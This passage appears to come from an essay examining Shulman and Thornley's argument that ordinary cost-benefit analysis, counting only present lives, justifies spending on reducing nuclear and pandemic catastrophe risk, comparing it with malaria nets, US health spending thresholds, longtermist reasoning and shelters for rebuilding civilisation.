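If we count everyone now alive, the full programme costs about $80,000 per expected life saved, or $16,000 if it cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points. Charities that distribute malaria nets can save a life for about $5,000, and a net does most of its good within three years. A donor who wants to save as many present lives as possible should therefore fund nets rather than the programme as a whole.

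Individual projects could do much better. Superforecasters' estimates implied that spending $500 million on a crisis-communications network for nuclear-armed states would cut the nuclear risk by 1.2%. If a full-scale war has a 0.05% annual chance of happening and would kill five billion people, and the network takes three years to start working, then over ten years it would save lives for about $2,400 each. If AI ended the danger after five years, the network would work for only two years, and the cost per life would rise to about $8,300. The donor should then prefer the network on the longer timeline and the nets on the shorter one. If the war would kill one billion people, the donor should prefer the nets on both timelines.

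The US government doesn't usually face that choice, since most of its health spending goes to Americans. For them the full programme costs about $2.2 million per life saved, which is cheap by the standards of transport safety but less so by those of medicine. Health economists often ask whether a treatment costs less than $50,000 per additional year of healthy life. Shulman and Thornley calculate that at $100,000 per healthy year, the 0.1-point reduction is worth $412 billion, barely more than the programme costs. At $50,000 it would be worth half as much, which is less than the programme costs. They reply that the lower threshold dates from the 1990s and has no particular moral significance. That is a fair criticism, but the programme still has to compete with cheaper treatments that Americans don't receive.

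The risk estimates are weak as well. The figures for each decade come from dividing Ord's rounded estimates for a century equally, so they are no more precise than those estimates. For engineered pandemics, the superforecasters' estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 works out at about 0.1% a decade, a third of the rate that Ord's 3% implies. The nuclear calculation is more robust. Shulman and Thornley think it would be reckless to put the chance of a full-scale war this century below 1%. Even at 1%, the nuclear measures would pay for themselves if they removed about 1.5% of the risk.

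### How much less it supports than longtermism

Counting only present lives limits how much spending can be justified. On the assumptions in the nuclear table, eliminating all risk of nuclear war for a decade would be worth $3.3 trillion to Americans. A longtermist who thinks the future is astronomically valuable might pay far more for a much smaller reduction in existential risk. The difference is smaller on the simple model in *High risk, low reward*, where saving this century is worth at most one more century of human life.

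Shulman and Thornley argue that the extra money would buy little additional safety, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies funding the best projects, and later ones would reduce some of the same risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories that halved the first chance would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point. If better detection had already halved the second chance, the same laboratories would reduce it by only a quarter of a point.

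The example shows how returns can fall, but not how quickly they do in practice. A longtermist could also reply that a quarter of a percentage point is still worth an enormous amount. She would also value moving money between risks, since a budget based on present lives gives nuclear war much more weight than she would.

The two approaches differ most over refuges, which are shelters where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation. A refuge for 10,000 Americans would save at most 185 lives in expectation over the decade, worth about $0.7 billion after discounting. To a longtermist, those few survivors could keep the catastrophe from ending human history. Shulman and Thornley would let the government pay for refuges if citizens wanted them for moral reasons. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 each per year, the annual budget would be $1.65 billion.
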